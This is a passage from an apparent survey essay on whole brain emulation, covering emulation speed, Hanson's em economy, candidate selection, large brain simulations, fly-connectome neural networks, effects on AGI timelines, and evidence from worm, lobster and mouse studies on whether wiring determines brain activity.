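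Neither advantage improves the individual thoughts. Bostrom distinguishes speed and collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence, which could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all. A thousand Annas have the same training and blind spots, so they may all miss the same idea. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because Anna would have better ideas after ten extra years of study than after one. But she would gain knowledge and practice in those years while still having the same brain.

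Ten thousand person-years of research would not produce 10,000 times the discoveries of one person-year. A commenter on the guide reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, judging from four lists of major advances, and blames the way science is organised. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thinks the easy experiments had already been done. Lists of great discoveries are a poor measure, since people may remember about the same number from each generation however many there were. Still, if either commenter is even partly right, adding researchers brings diminishing returns, and adding identical researchers probably brings them sooner.

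Running emulations faster would not speed up the outside world. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of a mind at 10,000 times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon but would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That estimate is somewhat too long, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. Cells would still divide at their usual rate, and a five-year drug trial would still take five years, which would feel like fifty to an emulation running at ten times human speed.

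Distance matters more to emulations that run faster. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction.

The emulation might also cope badly. At a thousandfold speed, a calendar month would feel like more than 80 years. Moravec thinks people living this way would soon want to make themselves less easily bored, and would then need larger memories. If he is right, an emulation that runs for long at very high speed may not stay faithful to the original brain.

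### Hanson's economy of emulations

*The Age of Em* explores what would happen if companies could cheaply make emulations, which Hanson calls "ems". An employer trains one em for a job and copies it as often as there is work. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people, with the copies of each person forming a "clan". Because copies are cheap to make, clans competing for the same jobs push wages down. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em once ems of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful small adjustments to minds are available.

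"Spurs" do most of the work in this economy. They are copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire when the day's task is done. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is usually lost, so employers still need some longer-lived ems who gain experience. Hanson thinks these ems' minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular conditions, and that after a few centuries of subjective time they can no longer compete with younger ems.

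Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce other equipment, whereas raising one today takes about twenty years. The speed at which ems think is a smaller reason.

In Hanson's economy, an emulation of a specific person is also a general worker. Employers want an emulation of John because a human brain can learn almost any job, and because his already has his skills and his habit of finishing things. A species-generic emulation would have the learning ability without the skills, so somebody would have to raise it, although a million copies could share the cost of one upbringing. Commercial demand would therefore favour preserving much of the individual, but not everything that matters to John. An employer would lose little if the scan blurred his memories of his children, and nothing if the emulation didn't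 count as the original John surviving.

Hanson's forecast explicitly assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise an em usefully, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. *Book review* (2016) considers the idea that human-level intelligence is so hard to understand one of the least certain parts of the scenario. The assumption about other AI looks less plausible now than it did in 2016, since nobody has emulated even a worm, while AI systems built without scanning anyone's brain already do a good deal of skilled work.

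### Whom to scan first

If a few people become the templates for most of the workforce, their characters matter a great deal. Hanson expects the market to choose them. Companies would first scan people at the peak of their careers, because early scans would destroy the brain and buyers would want skills they could use at once. Later they would scan younger people, who are better at learning. He expects the people chosen to be about as exceptional as Olympic champions, and also agreeable, conscientious and devoted to work.

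The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks selection would go further. He asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, em life would be roughly the opposite of most of Hanson's detailed picture. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, similarly argues that groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could outcompete groups whose members would not. Employers would then select people who were willing to let copies of themselves be deleted.

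Feygin and colleagues want the whole world to choose the volunteer together, though not by popular election, and they compare the decision to choosing a god. They want a capable researcher between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, has long been satisfied with life, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power. They propose a long training period, an idea borrowed from the selection of the first American astronauts, so that the researchers can get to know the candidates and the candidates have time to withdraw. They would exclude project staff and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

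These are sensible precautions, but personality tests measure how someone behaves as one person among many, at the same speed as everyone else, and no candidate will have experience of being 1,000 people. An unusual flaw in the chosen person would also appear in every copy, which is a reason to scan several different people even if one seems best. Even a careful choice would determine only who was emulated first. If Hanson and Shulman are right about competition, later choices would depend on who was cheapest and most productive.

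### Whether human intelligence is general

Some people object that humans aren't generally intelligent. Bostrom describes human minds as a tiny cluster in the space of possible minds. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed so slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it, and that even the great philosophers were barely able to do it. An emulation would inherit any such limits.

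This counts against the idea that an emulation could solve every problem, but the emulation could still be called an artificial general intelligence, because the usual standard for that is human ability. Chalmers also considers the view that intelligence is many separate abilities rather than a single thing. The argument still holds on that view, since a faithful emulation would have whichever abilities the original person had.

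A harder problem is that no one person has the full range of human abilities. Anna can learn to drive a lorry or keep accounts, but an emulation of her might never manage research mathematics, however long it ran. It would be a general intelligence only in the sense that she is one. Emulations of a varied group would come closer to the full range. Age at scanning also matters, because an emulation of someone who has almost stopped learning would have their knowledge but little of the flexibility that makes intelligence general.

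### A brain without its body or company

Another objection is that brains don't produce general intelligence by themselves. People learn what objects are by handling them, make decisions partly based on bodily feelings, and rely on other people for language and most of what they know. On this view, an emulated brain alone is only part of the system that was intelligent.

Defenders of emulation mostly accept that it would need a body. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists simulating a body and an environment among four essential technologies. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing a simulated animal body by connecting a real animal's brain to it and seeing whether the animal is fooled. If it is, that would be good evidence that the simulation supplies what that brain needs, at least for the length of the test.

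An adult's emulation would also start with everything the person had already learned from having a body. People who lose their sight or the use of their limbs go on reasoning and learning, which suggests that a mature mind can do without much of its usual input. But they keep their heartbeat, hormones and digestion, so their experience doesn't show that an emulation could do without those. If mood and attention depend on detailed signals from the gut, modellers will have to include those signals. This adds more work of the same kind, unless the list of things to include never ends.

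The objection is stronger against a species-generic emulation built from averaged data. Such an emulation would have no past, and unless its builders gave it an adult's learned connections, it would need something like a childhood, with a growing body and people who talked to it. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second pause in a conversation would last almost 17 minutes for the emulation, so it would need to run much more slowly or talk with other emulations instead.

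## General intelligence from brain research without copying anyone

Researchers might build a species-generic emulation from data averaged over many brains, without having to record one person's synapses. Whether the emulation could think like an adult depends on how much adults' wiring has in common.

### Why an average brain would have to grow up

Researchers can average the number of neurons in a region, the mix of cell types, or the probability that one type connects to another across brains, but they can't average learned knowledge in the same way, because different brains store the same knowledge in different connections.

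Suppose two people each use a pair of neurons to subtract y from x. In one person, neuron 1 carries x and excites an output cell, while neuron 2 carries y and inhibits it. In the other person, the roles are swapped. If a modeller averages the two brains neuron by neuron, each neuron carries half of x plus half of y, and its exciting and inhibiting effects cancel out, so the average brain outputs zero for every subtraction. The modeller could avoid this by matching neurons by role first, but in a real brain that would require knowing what each neuron does.

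The information people share from birth is probably much more compact. The human genome has about three billion letters and an adult brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, so genes can't specify each connection. They must encode rules for growing a brain that then learns.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes theorises that the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits for things like hunger and social instincts. If he is right, data averaged across brains might supply the drives and a newborn's learning machinery, but not what an adult knows.

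Such an emulation would need a childhood, and simulating one requires accurate rules for plasticity. These are hard to obtain because electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so researchers can't use it to watch the same synapse change over weeks of learning. An 18-year childhood would also take more than 2,000 years at a 120th of natural speed, which is about how fast Fudan University's human-scale simulation runs.

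Builders could avoid simulating a childhood by scanning one adult imperfectly. People with amnesia often lose many personal memories but keep their language and skills, so a scan too poor to preserve the person might still produce a capable adult. But amnesia usually follows damage to particular parts of the brain, whereas a poor scan would introduce errors everywhere, which might ruin language as well.

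### What the large simulations reproduced

The longest attempt to build a brain from general data was the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram led in Switzerland from 2005 to 2024. According to its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the project aimed to model the whole mouse brain by combining what researchers knew with what they could infer. Schons notes that the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged for wiring is about one cubic millimetre, so rodent models rely on assumptions about which neurons connect.

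In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The model's activity switched between synchronised and unsynchronised states as the modellers changed the simulated chemical conditions. Later partial models of the rat brain reached 4.2 million neurons. The project says it developed all the main algorithms needed to build faithful digital copies of brains, but this claim is only about building them. As of October 2025, according to Schons, no rodent brain model had controlled a simulated body, so nobody could test whether one would find food or learn a maze.

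Markram also founded the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Its expected funding was €1 billion, but it received €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Schons credits the two efforts with useful tools and data, though several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

Other teams ran very large simulations early on. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2007 IBM simulation of 8 million neurons with completely random connections. By 2012, IBM researchers had simulated 65 billion neurons with wiring based on the macaque brain, running 388 times slower than real time. The paper's Fudan team complains that such work simulated billions of neurons "without any brain functions".

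*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's attempt to do better with its own human-scale model. The team divided an MRI scan of one man's brain into 23,863 blocks, each three millimetres across, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used a scan of the brain's fibre tracts to set the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another, then assigned the individual connections at random according to those probabilities.

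The model had almost 50 trillion parameters, far more than brain scans could determine. The team therefore assumed that the synaptic strengths of similar neurons in the same block followed a common distribution. They estimated these distributions with a smaller model of 200 million neurons, then drew the full model's strengths at random from them. The finished model resembles one man's brain at the scale of a few millimetres, but its finer details don't match any particular person's brain.

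When the man was resting, the model's simulated scan matched his real one with an average correlation of 0.93. The match is less impressive because the team had continually adjusted the model to follow that same scan. The model also produced beta rhythms, waves of activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, in several regions beneath the cortex.

A second test used 30 pictures, which the man had rated for pleasantness while in the scanner. The model could not take images as input, so the researchers estimated what input would reproduce the activity in the man's primary visual cortex, injected it into the model, and let it spread. The model's activity correlated with his real scan at about 0.98 in the visual region, where they had fitted it, but at only about 0.52 on average across the brain and 0.35 in the brainstem. They then trained a linear formula to predict the man's ratings from his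 own brain activity and applied it to the model's activity. The resulting predictions correlated with his ratings at 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

The model passed on a signal from a man who was looking at the pictures rather than judging them itself, and enough information remained for the formula to use. The result is still informative about anatomy, since the match was better in regions with more connections to the visual area. But the model leaves out plasticity, so it couldn't have acquired a skill.

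Models like this are better suited to questions about how activity spreads. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024), for example, uses a version with 9.45 million neurons, in which each of 378 brain areas is a random network.

Brains also produce rhythms during sleep and under anaesthesia, so reproducing those rhythms reaches level 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder at most. These simulations aren't evidence against generic emulation either. Nobody trained them to do anything, and an artificial neural network with random weights is also useless before training, however large it is. More computing power alone wouldn't fix this. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a review which found that a digital brain's fidelity depends fundamentally on how much of the living brain researchers can measure.

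### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Brain research could also lead to intelligent machines if engineers learned a principle from part of a brain and built it into an ordinary AI system. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that a push for emulation might produce this kind of AI first, and that such an AI might be especially unsafe.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect that order. Modellers can't include every molecule, so they have to find out which details matter, and he thinks they can do this only by understanding how each part of the brain works. Anyone who understood the brain's learning algorithms that well could program them directly, without scanning a brain.

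This conflicts with the hope expressed in the roadmap that a database of parts and local rules would be enough. If the roadmap is right, an emulation project would give AI developers fewer insights. But the project's database would still contain the rules for how synapses change and the typical wiring of the cortex. Together these might amount to the brain's learning algorithm, which engineers could try even if nobody could explain why it worked.

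Byrnes still thinks mapping brains is worth supporting. A connectome of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, which he compares to the trained parameters of an AI model, and gives only indirect information about the algorithm that did the learning. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, however, would help reveal the circuits behind innate drives, including compassion and other social instincts. Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives well before they understand the cortex, so that anyone who builds a brain-like AI knows how to give it good motives. He adds that having a human connectome ready would shorten the wait for emulation once scientists understood how brains work.

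The argument depends on Byrnes's division of the brain, which he presents as his own theory, and it matters most if brain-like algorithms lead to AGI. In 2023 he wrote that he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. They have since become much more capable, so the danger of revealing the cortex's algorithm is less important, and the first AGI is less likely to have anything like a hypothalamus. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more critical of emulation but makes a similar exception for mapping that doesn't try to work out the learning algorithm.

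In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals, concentrating on the circuits that generate reward. The animals would be a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Comparing their brains might show which circuits support cooperation, and AI developers could then imitate those circuits in the reward signals they use for training.

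No one has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal, so such maps would be new, and they would be useful to medicine even if they didn't help anyone build AI. They are much less certain to help with AI, because a wiring diagram doesn't show what a circuit computes, and a mechanism that bonds a vole to its mate may have no useful equivalent in a software agent.

Researchers in the wider field of NeuroAI, which tries to connect neuroscience with AI, differ in how much they expect from it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, recommends coordinated work on tools and data, partly because these would help neuroscience even if they did little for AI. It acknowledges that many of the approaches it covers are still speculative. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) predicts that the next set of ideas in AI will most likely come from this field. One of its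 reasons is that every major change of architecture in AI began where researchers were free to explore alternatives. That is a good argument for giving researchers freedom in any field, but it gives no reason to favor NeuroAI in particular.

Some people in brain emulation want to find better algorithms as well as safer ones. Andregg says Eon aims, among other things, to discover algorithms that evolution invented "in the most expensive training run in history". Schons makes a similar case based on efficiency, noting that a fruit fly walks, flies, courts and fights on about 0.014 kilocalories over its whole life. The comparison with training works best for insects, because evolution wired much of their behaviour directly. In humans, evolution produced a brain that learns, so a map of an adult brain mixes the learning machinery with what it has learned over decades.

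### Fly wiring in artificial networks

Several teams have used the fruit fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network, which directly tests whether evolved wiring helps. The most favourable result comes from Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They kept the fly's pattern of 25.6 million connections between 166,700 neurons but replaced the biological connection strengths with trained ones. For comparison, they scrambled the wiring while keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections the same.

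One task was adding pairs of numbers with sums up to 100. On sums that the networks hadn't seen in training, the fly wiring averaged 92.8% and the scrambled wiring 67.9%. The other task used a vocabulary of 100 words. A network had to match two sensations on a fly's legs to a description that listed them in the right order. Guessing would score about 17%. The fly wiring scored 71.4%, while 20 scrambled versions averaged 46.6% and the best reached 58.9%.

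The fly's wiring clearly contains something useful beyond the number of connections each neuron has, possibly something as simple as two-way connections. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with about 0.5% in the scrambled networks. Cho and colleagues suggest testing scrambled networks that keep this feature. If those did as well as the fly's wiring, an engineer could get the benefit by adding two-way connections, without a map of the fly's brain. A fully connected network with the same number of parameters did very badly on the language task, at 8.7%, but it had only 5,058 units, so this isn't a fair comparison with conventional AI.

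An earlier study, Dhiman's *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), gives reason for caution about such comparisons. Dhiman trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of moving edges. After five training steps, the fly wiring had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for a random network, but both networks had started with parameters already trained on the fly wiring. When both started from the same random values, the advantage disappeared.

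Dhiman's negative result is also limited. The training lasted only five or ten steps, and the strictest control made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring was still in place, whereas Cho and colleagues left less than 1% of it. The two studies don't really contradict each other, and Cho's newer study is the better test of whether wiring matters.

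*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) suggests why evolved wiring may be of little use to engineers. Among networks limited to the fly's total wiring length and mix of short and long connections, the real connectome did slightly better than the others at visual tasks. Networks without those limits did better still. The fly's wiring seems to be a good solution for seeing with short nerve fibres inside a tiny head, but software doesn't have those physical limits.

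Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the fruit fly connectome to control a simulated fly's body in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). After training, the simulated fly could walk, turn and change speed. They consider the wiring a powerful starting point for learning movement, but their controller takes longer to compute each step and uses more memory than an ordinary network.

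None of these studies from 2026 improved an AI system that people already use. At present, AI seems to help brain research more than brain research helps AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who map brains, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in their field.

### How much sooner AGI might come

A rough calculation suggests that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress. The world spends perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to how brains compute, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's total. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives 0.21% of a year, or about 18 hours. The result doesn't depend on how far away AGI is, because a longer wait leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to but also more spending by others.

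The 3% is the least certain number. Neuroscience clearly helped inspire the first artificial neural networks and the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition. It had little or nothing to do with backpropagation (the standard training method), transformers or diffusion models. On a generous count, neuroscience might deserve 20% of the credit over the whole history of AI, but nearer 5% over the past 15 years and almost none recently. With reasonable low and high values for both shares, the answer ranges from about four hours to four days. Using Schons's lower estimate of spending on basic neuroscience, $8 billion over ten years, would raise the central answer only to about a day and a half.

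Even if the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten, Bostrom's worry is a weak reason to oppose a project of this size, and an equally weak reason to fund one as a way of reaching AGI sooner. The calculation doesn't cover spending tens of billions, because it assumes that the new money is a small part of the field's funding.

The calculation also treats all relevant neuroscience as equally useful to AI. Emulation research might be more useful than average because it produces complete maps and measures how synapses change, which few other projects do. It might be less useful if Byrnes is right that maps of the cortex reveal little about how it learns.

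A more serious problem is that progress might come from one large discovery. Suppose that in any decade there is a 20% chance that neuroscience supplies an idea that saves AI developers five years. If the field spends $15 billion in that decade, $100 million buys about a one in 750 chance of producing that idea. The average gain is about two and a half days, but the actual gain would almost certainly be nothing, with a tiny chance of five years. Someone worried about a sudden jump in AI capabilities could reasonably care more about that tiny chance than about the average. The chance shrinks further if AGI arrives before the research is finished, and Marblestone and Payne's maps alone would take five years.

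## Whether wiring determines brain activity

Emulation, whether for survival or for general intelligence, requires a model built from a scan to behave like the scanned brain. If the wiring largely determines the activity, a big enough scanning project would supply most of what an emulation needs. If it doesn't, the scan has to capture much more than the wiring, or modellers have to get the rest from recordings of the living brain.

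The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's slogan "I am my connectome" expresses the strong view that wiring determines brain activity. Mineault (2026) quotes it in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and gives a good example in its favour. Some neurons in a fruit fly's brain form a physical ring, and their connections move activity around it as the fly turns, so the ring works as a compass. In most circuits, function is much harder to infer from wiring, and Mineault notes that learning accounts for much of the function of the mammalian cortex.

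### What the map leaves out

Suppose a connectome shows ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B. To predict what B does when A fires, a modeller also needs to know whether the synapses excite or inhibit B, how much current they pass and how long the signal takes. B's reaction also depends on its own electrical properties, including how many ion channels it has of each type, and there are dozens of types. A standard connectome records little of this, so modellers have to guess or fit the rest.

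Maps can miss connections too. Gap junctions, which pass current between cells without a chemical messenger, are often incomplete even in maps of the worm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Neuromodulators can drift through the fluid between cells, leaving no fibre to trace. Glia appear in the images, but their role is unresolved.

### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is the best animal for testing how much these omissions matter. In 1986, biologists published a map of its nervous system with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, pieced together from five animals. They have since mapped about ten more worms. So for 40 years researchers have had roughly the wiring map of a worm that connectome enthusiasts want for humans, but they still can't emulate a worm.

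Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring map predicts signalling. They bred worms with a light-sensitive protein in each neuron, so that a laser could activate neurons one at a time. Each neuron also contained an indicator that glows when the neuron is active. They held each worm still, activated a neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and watched the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%) the second neuron responded consistently enough to count as functionally connected. The criterion was strict, so the true number is probably higher.

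Activating one neuron was more likely to have a reliable effect on another if the two were directly connected, and the likelihood fell as the shortest route between them through the wiring got longer. But many directly connected pairs showed no reliable effect.

A signal can travel between two neurons through other neurons, so counting only the synapses that directly connect them isn't a fair test. The team therefore built a simulation from the connectome and stimulated its neurons. They used gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. Real responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones, but the overall fit was very poor. R² was below zero, meaning the simulation's predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time.

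Randi and colleagues tested whether the wiring was right but the assumed strengths and signs were wrong. Signs are hard to infer. For example, the worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY by releasing a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. The researchers chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

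Some of the missing signals were carried by peptides, which neurons can release outside synapses and which drift to any cell with a suitable receptor. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, signalling matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, sometimes taking less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow background influence.

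These results are strong evidence that the standard worm connectome, with the usual assumptions, doesn't predict how signals travel, but weaker evidence about what a better scan could do. The experiment used different worms from those whose wiring was mapped, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. The genetic additions also slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for normal worms. A scan that labelled molecules could reveal many of the wireless routes, since most of the 53 pairs have matching peptides and receptors. Randi and colleagues also note that drifting peptides may suit a tiny animal particularly well, and that larger brains might limit the peptides' speed and reach.

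### Chemical states and worm models

Peptides and other modulators also change how a circuit works over minutes or hours. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, note that a small network of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces many different activity patterns when experimenters apply different modulators. The wiring stays the same. Eve Marder, who studies this network, and Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, are the best-known advocates of the view that a connectome contains many possible circuits and that the brain's chemical state determines which one is active.

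Randi and colleagues found that the same neuron sometimes responded to its partner on one trial but not on the next, and that the sign of the response sometimes changed. They attribute this partly to neuromodulation and to the network's earlier activity. If that is right, a model with Anna's wiring but no neuromodulators would have one circuit where her brain has many, and that circuit might never operate in her brain.

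According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides. This includes BAAIWorm, a 2024 model and one of the most ambitious so far. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body that has 96 muscles and sends sensory feedback to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags through a chemical gradient much as a real one does, and it crawls forward badly if the modellers remove the synapses. It doesn't reproduce the worm's other behaviour, such as sleep or learning.

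BAAIWorm's builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the others' properties by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in real recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because they fitted the synapses to these correlations, the match shows that some set of synaptic strengths produces roughly the right activity, but the worm's own strengths could be quite different.

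Stimulating the model's neurons would be a harder test. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a smaller model of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Its builders activated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map with the one Randi and colleagues measured.

### Different settings that produce the same rhythm

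The most famous demonstration that circuits with different settings can produce the same activity is a study of the lobster's pyloric rhythm, which moves muscles in the stomach. The rhythm has three phases, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to very strong, and five or six versions of each neuron, with different mixtures of ion channels. Combining the 150 sets of neurons with the 135,000 sets of synapses gave 20,250,000 circuits.

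They had also measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in 99 lobsters. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. These circuits included all 150 sets of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. Some groups of circuits had rhythms within 10% of each other on every feature, yet most of their synapses varied over the whole range of strengths.

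The simulations also showed that circuits with exactly the same synapses but different neurons can behave differently. One produced the right sequence of bursts, another fired them in the wrong order, and in a third, two of the three cells were silent. So even a map with the exact strength of every synapse wouldn't determine the activity unless it also recorded the properties of the cells. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* follows this up with 100 different sets of conductance values that produce similar rhythms, and finds that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own properties. This is a difficulty for connectomics, which measures synapses much better than it measures ion channels.

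Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models can reveal how real circuits are built. Their doubt is reasonable, because a lobster might use only a small part of the range that works in a simulation. Prinz and colleagues say that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work under various modulators. But they also cite measurements showing that the density of a given channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold from one animal to another, so real circuits do seem to vary a good deal.

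Builders of a species-generic emulation may only need to find one of many settings that work, though they would still need to search, since about 98% of the lobster circuits failed. Having many working settings is a problem for emulating an individual, because a model could match all of Anna's recorded activity with the wrong cells and synapses, and then behave differently from her when she was ill, took a drug or learned something new.

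### Using recordings to fill the gaps

If a wiring map doesn't specify the cells' properties, recordings from some neurons might narrow them down. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how many recordings this takes. They used an artificial network, the "teacher", to represent the brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's exact connectome but not its neurons' individual properties, such as how strongly each responds to input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

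The student model predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance when it had the connectome, but failed without it. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the number of neurons.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, drive all the others, and every other neuron's activity is the sum of what arrives through its synapses. The connectome shows that neuron 1 has three synapses from P and one from Q, while neuron 2 has one from P and two from Q. At some moment, recordings put neuron 1 at 11 and neuron 2 at 7. If p and q are the activities of P and Q, then:

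3p + q = 11

p + 2q = 7

So p is 3 and q is 2. Neuron 3, which nobody has recorded, has two synapses from P and four from Q, so its activity must be 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. Predicting a thousand more neurons driven by P and Q wouldn't require any more recordings, but a third independent driver would require one. Without the map, the activity of neurons 1 and 2 would reveal nothing about neuron 3.

Real neurons also differ in how strongly they respond. If neuron 3 responds only half as strongly as the others, its activity is 7, and the map doesn't show this. The student has to infer such differences indirectly. For example, if neuron 3 sends signals to a recorded neuron, a wrong guess about neuron 3 will tend to cause errors in the student's prediction of the recorded neuron's activity.

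The result is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that a good map could make up for many missing recordings. But the student was given a complete map and the general form of the teacher's equations, and nobody has either for a real brain. In the worm, fitting the strength and sign of every mapped connection still gave poor predictions, probably in part because the map lacked the peptide routes. The dimensionality of brain activity may also be much higher over a whole life than in a short experiment. An animal held still in front of a screen probably uses few of the patterns its brain can produce, so far more recordings may be needed to predict its activity over a lifetime than during the experiment.

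### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for things like "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come fairly close. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team recorded about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched films and moving patterns. They then cut that part of its brain into nearly 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have corrected the tracing for only some of the neurons. The tissue is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

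Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. They had matched 13,952 neurons in the recordings to neurons in the map, but tracing a neuron's outgoing fibres by hand is slow, so they analysed the connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 partners. They compared these connected pairs with pairs whose fibres came within five micrometres of each other without forming a synapse.

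Connected neurons had more similar responses than neurons whose fibres came close without forming a synapse, both within and between visual areas. A shared preference for the same visual features predicted a synapse, but a shared preference for the same part of the visual field didn't once the team had allowed for how close the fibres were. Wiring and activity are therefore clearly related in the mouse cortex as well, but the relation is a statistical tendency and can't be used to predict what a particular neuron will do next.

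### Whether prediction amounts to emulation

The best predictions of activity in the mouse cortex come from a model that doesn't use the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the core of an artificial neural network on about 66,000 of these neurons, from eight mice, to predict how each neuron responds to video. To model a new mouse, they kept this core and fitted only the parts that vary from mouse to mouse.

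They scored the model by correlating its predictions with recorded activity, and adjusted the score so that 1 is the best possible given the neurons' noise. In the MICrONS mouse, the model's score for the median neuron was between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained on one session alone. Squaring the higher scores suggests that the model accounts for about 34% to 58% of the predictable variation. It also did well on drifting patterns and flashing dots, although it was trained only on natural videos.

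This is impressive, but the model is a simulation, not an emulation. Its core is made of standard machine-learning components that don't correspond to the mouse's cells, and each neuron appears only as an output, so the neurons don't affect each other. Silencing one neuron in a real mouse may change its neighbours' activity, but deleting that neuron from the model leaves every other prediction unchanged.

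The model contains some information about anatomy. From what it had learned about a neuron's responses, the researchers could identify which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to 32% of the time, against 9% by chance. That information is useful for research, but the model doesn't reproduce the anatomy itself.

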